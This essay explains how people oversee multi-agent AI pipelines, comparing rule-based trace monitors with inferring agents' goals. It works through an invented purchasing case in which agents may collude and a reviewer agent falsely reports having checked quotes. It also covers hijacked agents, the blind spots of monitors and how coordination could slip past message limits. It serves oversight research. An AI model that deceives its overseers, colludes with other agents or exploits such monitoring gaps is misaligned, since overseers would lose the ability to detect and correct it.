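# Overseeing Multi-Agent AI Systems: Reading Traces or Inferring Goals

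## Two ways to oversee a system of several AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, a program or an online service. The result of the call is added to the conversation before the next step. A multi-agent pipeline is a group of agents that complete a task by passing work, messages or files to one another. One agent might plan the work while another searches for information and a third acts on it.

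People cannot follow such a pipeline line by line as it runs. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) argue for continuous monitoring, citing the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They note that one agent may generate dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of others run beside it. Overseers therefore work from a trace, the record of a run, and usually leave the first reading to a monitor, a program or model that reads the trace and raises an alert.

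There are two broad ways to read a trace. Trace-level analysis applies rules, searches, statistics or trained detectors to the record without inferring what the agents want. Goal ascription explains and predicts behaviour by attributing an aim to an agent or group of agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contrasts two questions, "is this action allowed?" and "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" OpenAI had paused an internal model whose steps could each look acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. Trace-level analysis is close to what philosophers call the design stance, which predicts a system's behaviour from what people built or trained it to do. Goal ascription is close to the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by treating the system as having beliefs and goals.

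### What a trace contains

*When to Intervene?* (2026) defines an agent trace as the time-ordered record of an agent's actions, the observations that came back and, if available, its reasoning. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft industry standard for such records, requires the name of each operation (such as invoking an agent or executing a tool) and the type of error if the operation failed. It recommends recording the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. Recording the messages themselves is opt-in. An overseer reading a trace that follows these defaults could learn that two agents ran and roughly how much text they handled, but not what they wrote.

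In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and sorted the content of agent logs into five kinds: the context of the run, inputs and results, metadata such as timestamps and cost, the agent's written reasoning, and permissions. Few overseers will have all five. Wang, Sun and colleagues also warn that even a detailed log may not be enough evidence for the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

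An invented purchasing pipeline shows how that can happen. It has four agents. A planner divides up the job, a researcher collects quotes, a buyer places the order, and a reviewer has to approve the order first. An office manager asks for 40 chairs that meet the office's specification, at the lowest price, and the run leaves this trace:

| Time | Agent | Event | Recorded content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
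| 09:00:02 | Planner | Message to researcher | Get three quotes for 40 chairs; pass on the cheapest that meets the specification | Sent |
| 09:00:41 | Researcher | Tool call: get quote | Alder, $7,600 | Success |
| 09:00:58 | Researcher | Tool call: get quote | Birch, $6,900 | Success |
| 09:01:15 | Researcher | Tool call: get quote | Cedar, $9,400 | Success |
| 09:02:03 | Researcher | Message to buyer | Cedar is the best offer that meets the specification | Sent |
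| 09:02:30 | Buyer | Message to reviewer | Three quotes obtained; approval requested for Cedar, $9,400 | Sent |
| 09:02:34 | Reviewer | Message to buyer | Quotes checked; approved | Sent |
| 09:02:50 | Buyer | Tool call: place order | Cedar, $9,400 | Timeout, no order created |
| 09:03:20 | Buyer | Tool call: place order | Cedar, $9,400 | Success |

### Two readings of the same log

Suppose the overseer has written three rules. Zhang and colleagues distinguish single-event rules, which check only the current action, from sequence rules, which fire when both that action and earlier records match stated conditions. The first, a single-event rule, forbids any order above $10,000 without a human signature. It does not fire because the order is for $9,400. The second, a sequence rule, forbids approval unless the reviewer has opened the quotes. It correctly fires at 09:02:34. The reviewer answered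 within four seconds without making a tool call, so the message "Quotes checked" is false. The third, also a sequence rule, forbids two orders to one supplier for the same amount within five minutes. It mistakenly fires at 09:03:20. The earlier call had timed out without creating an order, and the buyer was trying again.

None of these rules would catch the oddest thing in the log, which is that the office paid $2,500 more than Birch's price. An alert whenever the chosen quote is not the lowest would catch it, but somebody has to think of that rule beforehand. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, describe two failures of this sort in which every step returned a success code. In one, a medical scheduling agent cancelled a patient's appointment before securing a new slot, although the patient had asked to keep the old one until then. In the other, an agent that handled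 expense claims classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and paid the claim. A rule about the order of calls would have caught the cancelled appointment, but catching the misclassified claim takes a reader who knows what a sightseeing tour is. A reader could recognize both failures without inferring what the agent was trying to achieve, so reading for meaning is different from reading for aims.

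Another reader might ask what the purchasing sequence was for. The researcher recommended the most expensive quote, the reviewer approved it without looking, and the buyer placed the order. Each step could be a mistake, but the steps fit together well if their purpose was to get the order to Cedar. Unlike the rules, that hypothesis predicts that the next order will also go to Cedar, and it suggests looking at what links the researcher and the reviewer.

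This interpretation may also be wrong. Suppose the specification requires a fire-safety certificate and only Cedar's chairs have one. The certificate appears in the quote documents, but the trace kept only the price from them. In that case, the reader has mistaken a correct recommendation by the researcher and a careless approval by the reviewer for a conspiracy. The log is the same whether or not the certificate exists, so rereading it cannot distinguish the two cases. The overseer needs the quote documents or more runs.

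### What the overseer reads and how

The certificate case separates two questions that people often conflate when arguing about oversight, namely which evidence the overseer reads and how the overseer interprets it. A monitor can infer goals or match patterns whether it reads tool calls or the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by a view (the part of the trace it sees), a cadence (the points at which it evaluates the trace) and a scoring function (how it turns what it sees into a degree of suspicion). The view determines the evidence and the scoring function determines how it is interpreted, so either can change while the other stays fixed.

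| Evidence | Read by pattern | Read by inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: tool calls and their outputs | Alert on an approval with no earlier opening of the quotes | Infer from a series of orders that the pipeline is steering money to Cedar |
| Messages between agents | Search for supplier names; count messages per minute | Ask what the researcher wanted the buyer to believe |
| Reasoning: the chain of thought | Search for keywords; flag text that is statistically unusual | Ask what end the written plan serves |
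| Internal states: the model's numerical activity | Apply a classifier that learned from labelled past cases | Treat features linked to deception as a sign that the agent is trying to mislead |

The less expected combinations exist in practice. AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor, infers goals from actions. It gives a language model the user's request and the names and arguments of the agent's tool calls, and asks whether the latest call pursues a goal that the user did not set. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran it on recorded traces in which instructions planted in a tool's output had redirected the agent. Because the model is not shown tool output, it had to infer the foreign goal from the agent's actions without reading the planted instructions.

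LumiMAS (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring system for multi-agent pipelines, does the reverse. It looks for patterns in the agents' reasoning and detects unusual runs without inferring what the agents were trying to do. The system converts each text that an agent's model produces into a list of numbers, and combines these with figures such as how long each agent ran and how many tokens it used. The researchers train a neural network to reconstruct the numbers for each run. If the network reconstructs a run badly, that run is unlike the ones it learned from, and the system raises an alert.

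An LLM judge, a language model that classifies or scores a trace, can belong in either column of the table, depending on the question it is given. The judge that Zhang and colleagues built reads an agent's recent records, including its reasoning, and assesses effects, specifically whether the latest action has a harmful consequence, whereas AlignmentCheck assesses goals. The division is less clear than the table suggests, because a judge may well reason about an agent's goals before reaching a verdict about harm, and the verdict alone will not show whether it did.

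Whatever question a judge is asked, its answer is limited by the evidence it sees. Zhang and colleagues used a set of rules to choose which actions their judge would examine, then looked at the ten unsafe runs that only the judge without this filter had caught. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the benchmark records by the number of the page element, without the text on the button, so no rule could have identified what the agent had clicked.

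Research on AI control designs safeguards on the assumption that a model may be working against its overseers, so it does not have to infer the model's goal, as other approaches do.

### Collusion, deception and accident

If the three agents in the purchasing pipeline had steered the order on purpose, most people would call it collusion, and they would call the message "Quotes checked" deception. Both words seem to imply aims. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes collusion in general as secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, and AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes it as agents secretly collaborating against the rules or intended objectives of the system's designer. These descriptions share the idea that agents coordinate, usually covertly, for an end that their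 overseer or the wider system would reject. Without such an end, the agents' actions would only happen to line up.

Deception is similar. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) starts from a definition in which one party intentionally causes another's decision or action, and the other believes something false that the deceiver does not. This definition excludes errors, bugs and hallucinations (a model's confident fabrications).

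An accident can be explained without mentioning an aim. If the researcher misread $9,400 as $6,400, its recommendation of Cedar was false and cost the office money, but a complete explanation needs only the quote, the misreading and the result. If we call the same message deceptive, we also claim that the researcher sent it because it would give the buyer a false belief, and so we attribute an aim to the researcher.

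Two cases of pricing programs in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* help show how much of an aim is needed. In 2011, two simple programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until they were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Nobody gained from this, and nobody would call it collusion. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms, and investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude, though it also says that one can hardly ascribe an intent to collude to systems as basic as trading algorithms. Unlike the textbook price, the higher petrol prices were profitable, and an adaptive program tends to keep a strategy that increases profit.

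Some writers therefore define deception without requiring intention. *AI Deception* (2023), an early survey, requires that the false beliefs be systematically related to some outcome that the system's training or functioning promotes, but does not strictly require that the system have a goal of producing them. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, give three observable signs that distinguish deception from error: the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments can show that it changes what the receiver believes and does.

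An overseer could test the researcher agent for these signs by running the purchase a few hundred times with the suppliers' names, prices and certificates shuffled. If the agent is only misreading prices, its errors should favour each supplier about equally often. If its false recommendations keep favouring Cedar, they need another explanation, but that could be a habit of preferring the name, learned in training. To rule out the habit, the overseer has to show that the falsehood tracks some benefit to the agent, which requires saying what counts as a benefit to it. The functional definitions therefore still depend on a claim about the agent's aims, though it is much weaker than the one the philosophical definitions require and experiments can check it. A single trace will seldom be enough to show whether an agent meets the functional definitions.

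An agent's behaviour is deceptive in this sense if it leads an overseer, a scorer or another agent to believe something false, and if training or the agent's own planning selected the behaviour for that effect.

### Measures of detection

An overseer can compare monitors by their detection rate, the share of bad runs that trigger an alert, and their false positive rate, the share of harmless runs that do. A more sensitive setting raises both. On a benchmark of workplace tasks, the LLM judge of Zhang and colleagues caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones when it examined every action. When their rules selected what the judge examined, it caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%, using less than a third of the tokens. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed run causes and how much effort a needless investigation takes.

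AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) lets researchers compare detectors without first fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In tests by Pramod and colleagues on runs with planted instructions, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52.

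What AUROC does not reveal is how many of a monitor's alerts are real. That share, the precision, depends on how common the bad runs are. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 involves collusion, and that a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be a very good monitor by present standards. In a million runs there are 100 colluding ones, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless runs, which makes 9,999 false alerts. Of 10,089 alerts in all, 90 are real: about 1 in 110. In general, with π for the share of bad runs,

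precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The formula supports that conclusion. If the monitor caught every colluding run instead of 90% of them, 1 alert in 101 would be real, which is barely an improvement. For half the alerts to be real at the 90% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

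Detectors tend to look more precise in published results than they would be where failures are rare, because researchers need plenty of bad runs to test on. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a set of runs where 87% were failures. It calculates that the same sort of detector, with a false positive rate of 10%, would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. Abbasi and colleagues found that a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were under attack. AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930 on a different benchmark, but with the openly available model they ran it on,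 and at its released setting, fewer than 1 in 10 of its alerts would be real at the same attack rate.

A monitor's flag rate also depends on whether one counts tool calls or whole episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests whether an activation probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numerical states, can catch agents leaking information. Of the tool calls that the probe flagged, 24% were real leaks. The probe's nominal flag rate was 5% of calls, but an episode contains many calls, and 59% of episodes had at least one flag. A pipeline of four agents makes more calls than one agent does, so even a low false positive rate per call can mean that someone has to review most episodes.

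Some harmless runs are also harder to clear than others. Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of hard negatives, harmless cases that look like attacks, among the sessions given to their detector. At an attack rate of 2%, changing this share alone moved the detector's precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the purchasing pipeline, the hard negative is the run in which only Cedar's chairs have the certificate.

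## Theory: when a group of agents can be said to have a goal

When we say that the purchasing pipeline was steering its order to Cedar, we attribute one goal to three agents. Philosophers asked what could justify attributing goals to machines and organisations long before language models existed. Much of the recent mathematical work on this question starts from Daniel Dennett's answer, which is that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps us predict what the system will do.

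### Three ways to predict a machine

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a chess player might predict a computer opponent's next move. In the physical stance, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would work in principle but take too much work to be practical, and people mostly keep it for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. In the design stance, a player who knows the program follows its instructions, assuming that each part does its job. Neither method is manageable against a good chess program, so the player takes the intentional stance, working out the best move given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the computer has, and expecting the computer to make that move.

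The easier stances rest on more assumptions. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks down. An intentional prediction also fails if the machine works as designed but the design is poor, because it depends on the machine finding the best move. Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious" and treats the choice of stance as a practical one. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

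An overseer can switch stances in the same way. The design stance is enough to explain the buyer's retry in the purchasing log, and attributing a goal would add nothing to the explanation.

*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2020) separates an "intentional designer" version of the design stance from a "teleological" one, and concludes that the design stance then no longer sits between the physical and intentional stances. Similarly, the oversight rule that a reviewer must open the quotes before approving them already reflects somebody's view of what a reviewer is for. Trace-level analysis therefore relies on purposes too, but these are the designer's, and the overseer doesn't have to infer them from the agents' behaviour.

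### What makes a goal worth ascribing

People can describe almost anything as wanting something. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician who explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. One can also say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett's standard for a real believer is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

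He also gives rules for using it. We attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been able to learn, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs or purpose. Then we work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation of where they came from. For the researcher agent, we assume by default that it wants the cheapest chairs that meet the specification and believes the information in the quotes. A desire to favour Cedar would need an explanation, such as a quirk of training or an instruction planted in a document.

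A goal can fit a system's behaviour without helping to predict it. Anyone who knows that a parked car's handbrake is on can already predict that the car will stay where it is, so saying that it wants to stay there doesn't improve the prediction. An overseer should therefore ascribe a goal when doing so yields predictions that simpler descriptions miss.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact way to measure how much a description saves, which is to count bits. In his example, a program prints black squares on a grid of 900 dots and adds varying amounts of noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead send a short recipe (ten black dots, ten white, and so on) with a list of the exceptions. By a standard result in information theory, if each dot has a 1% chance of being wrong, the most compact list of exceptions takes about 73 bits on average. At 25%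 noise it takes about 730 bits, and at 50% it takes all 900, so the recipe saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the data. A goal is a recipe of this kind for behaviour. It gets some of the behaviour wrong, but it is useful as long as the list of exceptions stays short.

Attributing goals is especially useful for predicting a result that can be reached by different routes. In a passage from *True Believers*, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett compares an Earthling who predicts what people will do from what they want with a Martian who charts every physical path. The Earthling's correct predictions look like a marvel to the Martian. Dennett writes that patterns of belief and desire absorb physical variations that "might as well be considered random".

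### From one agent to a group

This test can apply to a group as well as to a single machine or person. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies it to organisations. On this view, known as interpretivism, a company has beliefs and goals, in the same sense that anything does, if people can reliably explain and predict what it does by ascribing them to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite Tollefsen among the writers who explore how collectives "from ant colonies to corporate boards" can act as coherent agents.

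Christian List and Philip Pettit require more structure. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises their account, in which a group is an agent in its own right when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both. The members need not share any beliefs or desires. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an earlier account of corporations, in which the philosopher Peter French located this capacity in a company's organisation chart and decision-making rules. These combine what individuals intend and do into a corporate decision.

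List and Pettit are known for showing that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose the purchasing pipeline has three reviewers, who vote separately on whether an offer meets the specification and whether it is within budget. The pipeline places the order if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

| Reviewer | Meets the specification? | Within budget? | Would place the order? |
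|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The pipeline places the order even though two of its three reviewers would refuse it. An overseer who knew only how each reviewer would decide alone would predict a refusal. To predict correctly, the overseer needs to know how the pipeline combines the votes.

A pipeline that works properly may well be a group agent on these accounts, because it keeps a record of the quotes and a statement of the task, and its agents act on both. If so, its goal is the one the user assigned, to buy chairs at the lowest price. An overseer who suspects collusion is therefore comparing two group goals to see whether "get the order to Cedar" predicts the pipeline's behaviour better than the assigned goal does.

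The group goal also has to predict something that the members' separate goals don't. Suppose the researcher prefers Cedar for reasons of its own, the reviewer approves whatever it sees, and the buyer follows recommendations. These three descriptions explain the whole log. They also predict that if Cedar's quote didn't reach the researcher, the researcher would recommend another supplier and the order would go there. But if the agents are jointly trying to get the order to Cedar, one of the others should notice and bring Cedar back in. If no such difference ever appears, the group goal is only shorthand for what the members are doing.

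### The objection that only members act

Some philosophers think that saying a group has a goal is always shorthand. Fourie reports Manuel Velasquez's objection that actions originate in a corporation's members, never in the corporation itself, which carries out their intentions but also shapes them. Velasquez later distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which belongs to beings with conscious minds, from the "as-if" intentionality that we attribute to groups by analogy or legal convention.

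In reply, List argues that our social-scientific theories represent firms, courts and states as agents with goals, and could not otherwise explain their behavior. Dennett would be more relaxed about the wording. He says of the chess computer that our predictions are the same whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots".

Velasquez's distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentions is also a weaker objection to group goals in a pipeline of AI agents than in a company. If intrinsic intentions require a conscious mind, and the agents lack one, then each agent's own goals are as-if goals too, and the distinction is no reason to prefer them to the group's.

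The objection is partly right about what an overseer should do next. An overseer can stop, retrain or replace only individual agents, and knowing that the group has a goal does not tell the overseer which of them to change. The objection is weaker when applied to prediction. Someone with a complete model of every member and of how the members are connected could predict everything the group does without mentioning a group goal. But someone could also predict the chess computer's moves from its circuits without mentioning a goal, and no overseer has such a complete model of a language model.

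### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's test into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. An agent may pursue the goal well or badly, so the method does not assume perfect play. For every average score that is attainable, it takes the most random way of behaving that attains it. The randomness keeps the method from building in assumptions that the goal does not require. From this set of model behaviours, it selects the one that best predicts what the agent does:

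MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(D | I) − log(1/n) ) ]

D is a decision, I is the information and other circumstances that directly influence it, n is the number of options, and p is one of the model behaviours. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a blind guess would predict it.

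In their example, cheese lies to the left or the right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it with probability 0.8. The model that best predicts the mouse uses the same probability, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip's is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

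We can also read the score as evidence that the mouse has the goal. Suppose the mouse makes ten such choices and heads for the cheese in eight of them. Those choices are about 7 times as probable if it has the goal as they are if it chooses by coin flip.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. If company policy fixes the supplier in advance, the researcher's messages would not count as steering the order, however strongly they favour Cedar. They also acknowledge that the measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure records only how well the goal predicts behaviour.

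For an overseer, the measure's larger limitation is that it compares behaviour only with chance. A reviewer that always approved the first quote on the list would get the top score for the goal "approve the first quote", although a one-line rule describes its behaviour just as well. A high score therefore rules out random behaviour but not the simpler descriptions that matter for Dennett's test. When the goal is unknown, the measure can still be applied by searching a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. Enlarging the class can never lower the score, so an overseer who considers enough utility functions will always find a goal that fits.

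### One system, many goals

Two papers examine how bad this problem can get. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system only by its behaviour, meaning the probabilities of its outputs given all inputs and outputs so far. An interpretation of the system consists of an imagined environment, which represents the system's beliefs, and an event in that environment that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that this event happens at least once.

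They find that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and usually many. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that for any deterministic system there is a goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. We can easily construct such a goal by saying that the system believes it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would permanently destroy its chance of success. This interpretation is useless because it can be made to fit any behaviour.

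More observation would not settle which interpretation is right. McGregor and colleagues assume a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. Even this theorist, who knows far more than a trace contains, cannot single out one interpretation. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope of telling agents from non-agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

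Part of the trouble is that different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same action. Dennett had already noted that the goals we ascribe to an agent depend on the beliefs we ascribe to it, and vice versa. A researcher agent might recommend Cedar because it wants Cedar to get the order, or because it wants the cheapest valid quote and believes that only Cedar's chairs have the fire-safety certificate. To infer the goal, the overseer needs independent evidence about what the agent believed, such as a record of the documents it opened.

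McGregor and colleagues say that their framework identifies the permissible interpretations but cannot rank them, and that it therefore leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. The theorem shows that fitting the behaviour is far too weak a standard, because everything meets it, but it does not refute Dennett's test. One goal can still be favoured over another because it is simple, because somebody stated it before seeing the data, or because it predicts new cases.

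### A single agent made of several

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same approach to groups. They begin with a detailed causal model of the members, each with its own decisions and goals, and then look for a simpler model in which one agent with one goal replaces several. The simple model is valid if it still correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes, for example by changing a payoff or forcing a decision. An overseer could make the change in the detailed model and translate the result into the simple model's terms, or translate the change first and then apply it to the simple model. If the simple model is valid, both methods give the same probabilities. If its single agent also acts rationally on its goal, the group is a collective agent.

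Their main example is an actor-critic algorithm, a common way of training programs by reward. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so neither aims at the reward itself.

An invented example shows why an actor and critic together can be said to want reward. A good state gives a reward with probability 0.9, and a bad state gives one with probability 0.2. Action A leads to the good state 70% of the time and action B 40% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 for A and 0.48 for B, so the actor chooses A. Swapping the two states' reward probabilities changes the predictions to 0.41 and 0.62, and the actor switches to B. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any such change, so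 "it wants reward" is a correct description of the pair but not of either member.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the results with a model that treats each country as one agent. They compared this model with a forecast that nothing would change. When countries decided by median vote, the one-agent model reduced the error by 88.6%. Under a scheme that maximises the citizens' total benefit, the reduction was 95%, but this was almost guaranteed because the total has the same mathematical form as the goal that the model gives each country. When each country picked a citizen at random and followed that person's wishes, the model did 9.3% worse than the no-change forecast. Some of that failure is noise, because nobody can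 know which citizen will be picked. Still, the citizens were the same throughout, and whether it helped to treat a country as an agent depended on the decision procedure.

A shared goal is not enough to make a group an agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. Their interests are identical, but if each gives its best response to the other, they can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Some experiments on collusion use this shortfall in reward, called regret, as a measure. If each agent instead chooses as if it were moving first and expects the other to adapt, the pair does behave as one agent.

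It is also possible to rule out a group goal. If each member would behave the same way whatever happened to the payoffs and the other members, then, under a further technical condition, the group is not an agent in any interesting sense. "Interesting" excludes goals such as indifference to everything, which is compatible with any behaviour and so predicts none. The result gives overseers a reason to check whether members adjust when the payoffs or the other members change.

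### What ten matching rounds are worth

An overseer can use probability theory to measure how strongly a record supports a joint plan. Suppose the purchasing pipeline runs ten times, and a round counts as matching if the researcher recommends Cedar and the reviewer approves without opening the quotes. A round matches with probability 0.8 if the agents have a joint plan and 0.3 if they have separate goals, since even then the researcher sometimes has a good reason to choose Cedar and the reviewer is often careless. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the rounds as independent.

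All ten rounds match. The joint plan gives this result a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and separate goals give it 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. The likelihood ratio is

(0.8 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 18,000.

Before seeing the data, the overseer put the odds of a joint plan at 1 to 1,000. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 18 to 1 in favour of the plan, or a probability of about 95%. The evidence from each round was weak, multiplying the odds by at most 2.7, but together the rounds made a strong case.

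The result is sensitive to exceptions, because each round that fails to match divides the odds by 3.5. With eight matches out of ten, the average that the joint plan predicts, the likelihood ratio falls to about 209 and the probability of a plan to about 17%. The result also depends on the rounds being independent. If all ten rounds used the same stored specification, and that specification favoured Cedar, they would be closer to one observation than to ten.

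### Copies that behave alike

The more serious weakness is that the calculation compared only two hypotheses. If the same language model runs all the agents, a third hypothesis is that the copies share a habit, such as trusting the most detailed quote, which happens to be Cedar's. The researcher recommends Cedar because its quote looks thorough, and the reviewer sees no need to check Cedar for the same reason. Nobody has planned anything, and no agent takes account of what the others do. This hypothesis can also give each round a matching probability of 0.8.

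The likelihood ratio between a joint plan and similar copies is then (0.8 / 0.8)¹⁰ = 1. The ten rounds are strong evidence against separate goals, but they don't help the overseer choose between the other two explanations. A thousand rounds wouldn't help either, so the overseer's odds between the two must stay the same as before.

Considering an explanation that the overseer had missed can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 for separate goals, 20 for similar copies and 1 for a joint plan. After ten matches, the probability is close to zero for separate goals, about 95% for similar copies and just under 5% for a joint plan. When the overseer had not considered similar copies, the same record led to a probability of 95% for a joint plan.

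An overseer who wants to separate the two needs evidence for which they make different predictions.

| Evidence | If the agents have a joint plan | If the copies share a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Some messages make sense only as arrangements for getting the order to Cedar | Messages deal with the assigned task |
| Intervention: limit messages to a fixed form with supplier and price | Matches become rarer, if the agents arrange the plan by message | Matches stay as common as before |
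| Changed incentive for one agent | The other agents adjust as well | Only the agent whose incentive changed behaves differently |

Messages are the only one of these that an ordinary trace may already contain. A message asking the reviewer to approve Cedar unseen would be far more likely under a plan than under a habit. Finding no such message is weaker evidence against a plan, because the trace may not have kept the text or the plan may need very little communication.

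Limiting the messages can show in ten rounds whether the agents are following a plan or a shared habit, which a thousand recorded rounds could not do. Suppose a plan depends on free messages, so without them it produces a match with probability 0.3, while a shared habit still produces one with probability 0.8. If three of the next ten rounds match, the likelihood ratio is about 340 in favour of the plan, and odds of 20 to 1 against it become 17 to 1 for it. If eight match, the ratio is about 209 in favour of the habit.

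That test fails if the agents can coordinate without talking. For example, an agent might reason that its copies will reach the same conclusion it does, and act on that. Jørgensen and colleagues mention agents that interact with copies of themselves as a case where the usual notion of rationality, in which each agent takes the others' behaviour as given, may not be the right one. Whether such reasoning counts as a plan is debatable, but it is more than a habit, because each agent chooses its part based on what it expects the others to do.

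Changing an incentive can help distinguish a joint aim from a shared preference. For example, an overseer might suspect that agents scored on how quickly orders go through are jointly aiming for speed. Cedar currently confirms orders fastest, so the overseer makes Birch the fastest supplier and tells only the buyer. If the agents are working together towards speed, the buyer should pass on the news and the researcher should start recommending Birch. If they only share a liking for detailed quotes, the researcher will keep recommending Cedar. If no agent adjusts, the overseer has learned that speed was the wrong guess, but the agents may still have another joint aim.

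Both experimental tests require rerunning the pipeline under controlled conditions, which is not always possible after an incident. Investigators who want to know whether a group of agents had a goal, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, may then have to start from the records alone.

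## Studies of recorded runs: failure taxonomies and log-based detectors

Researchers who work only from records have mostly asked why a run failed, which is a simpler question than whether a group of agents had a goal. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured failure rates between 41% and 86.7% for open-source multi-agent systems on standard programming, maths and general tasks.

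### A taxonomy built from traces

Cemri and colleagues classified failures in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). To avoid fixing the categories in advance, they had six experts examine 150 traces from five systems, note what had gone wrong, and compare and merge their notes until further traces added no new kinds of failure. Traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. Even with only one reader per trace, the experts would have had to read about five lines a second, so they probably skimmed much of the text.

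To make the definitions usable by other people, three annotators separately labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the list. They did this three times with different traces. By the end their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

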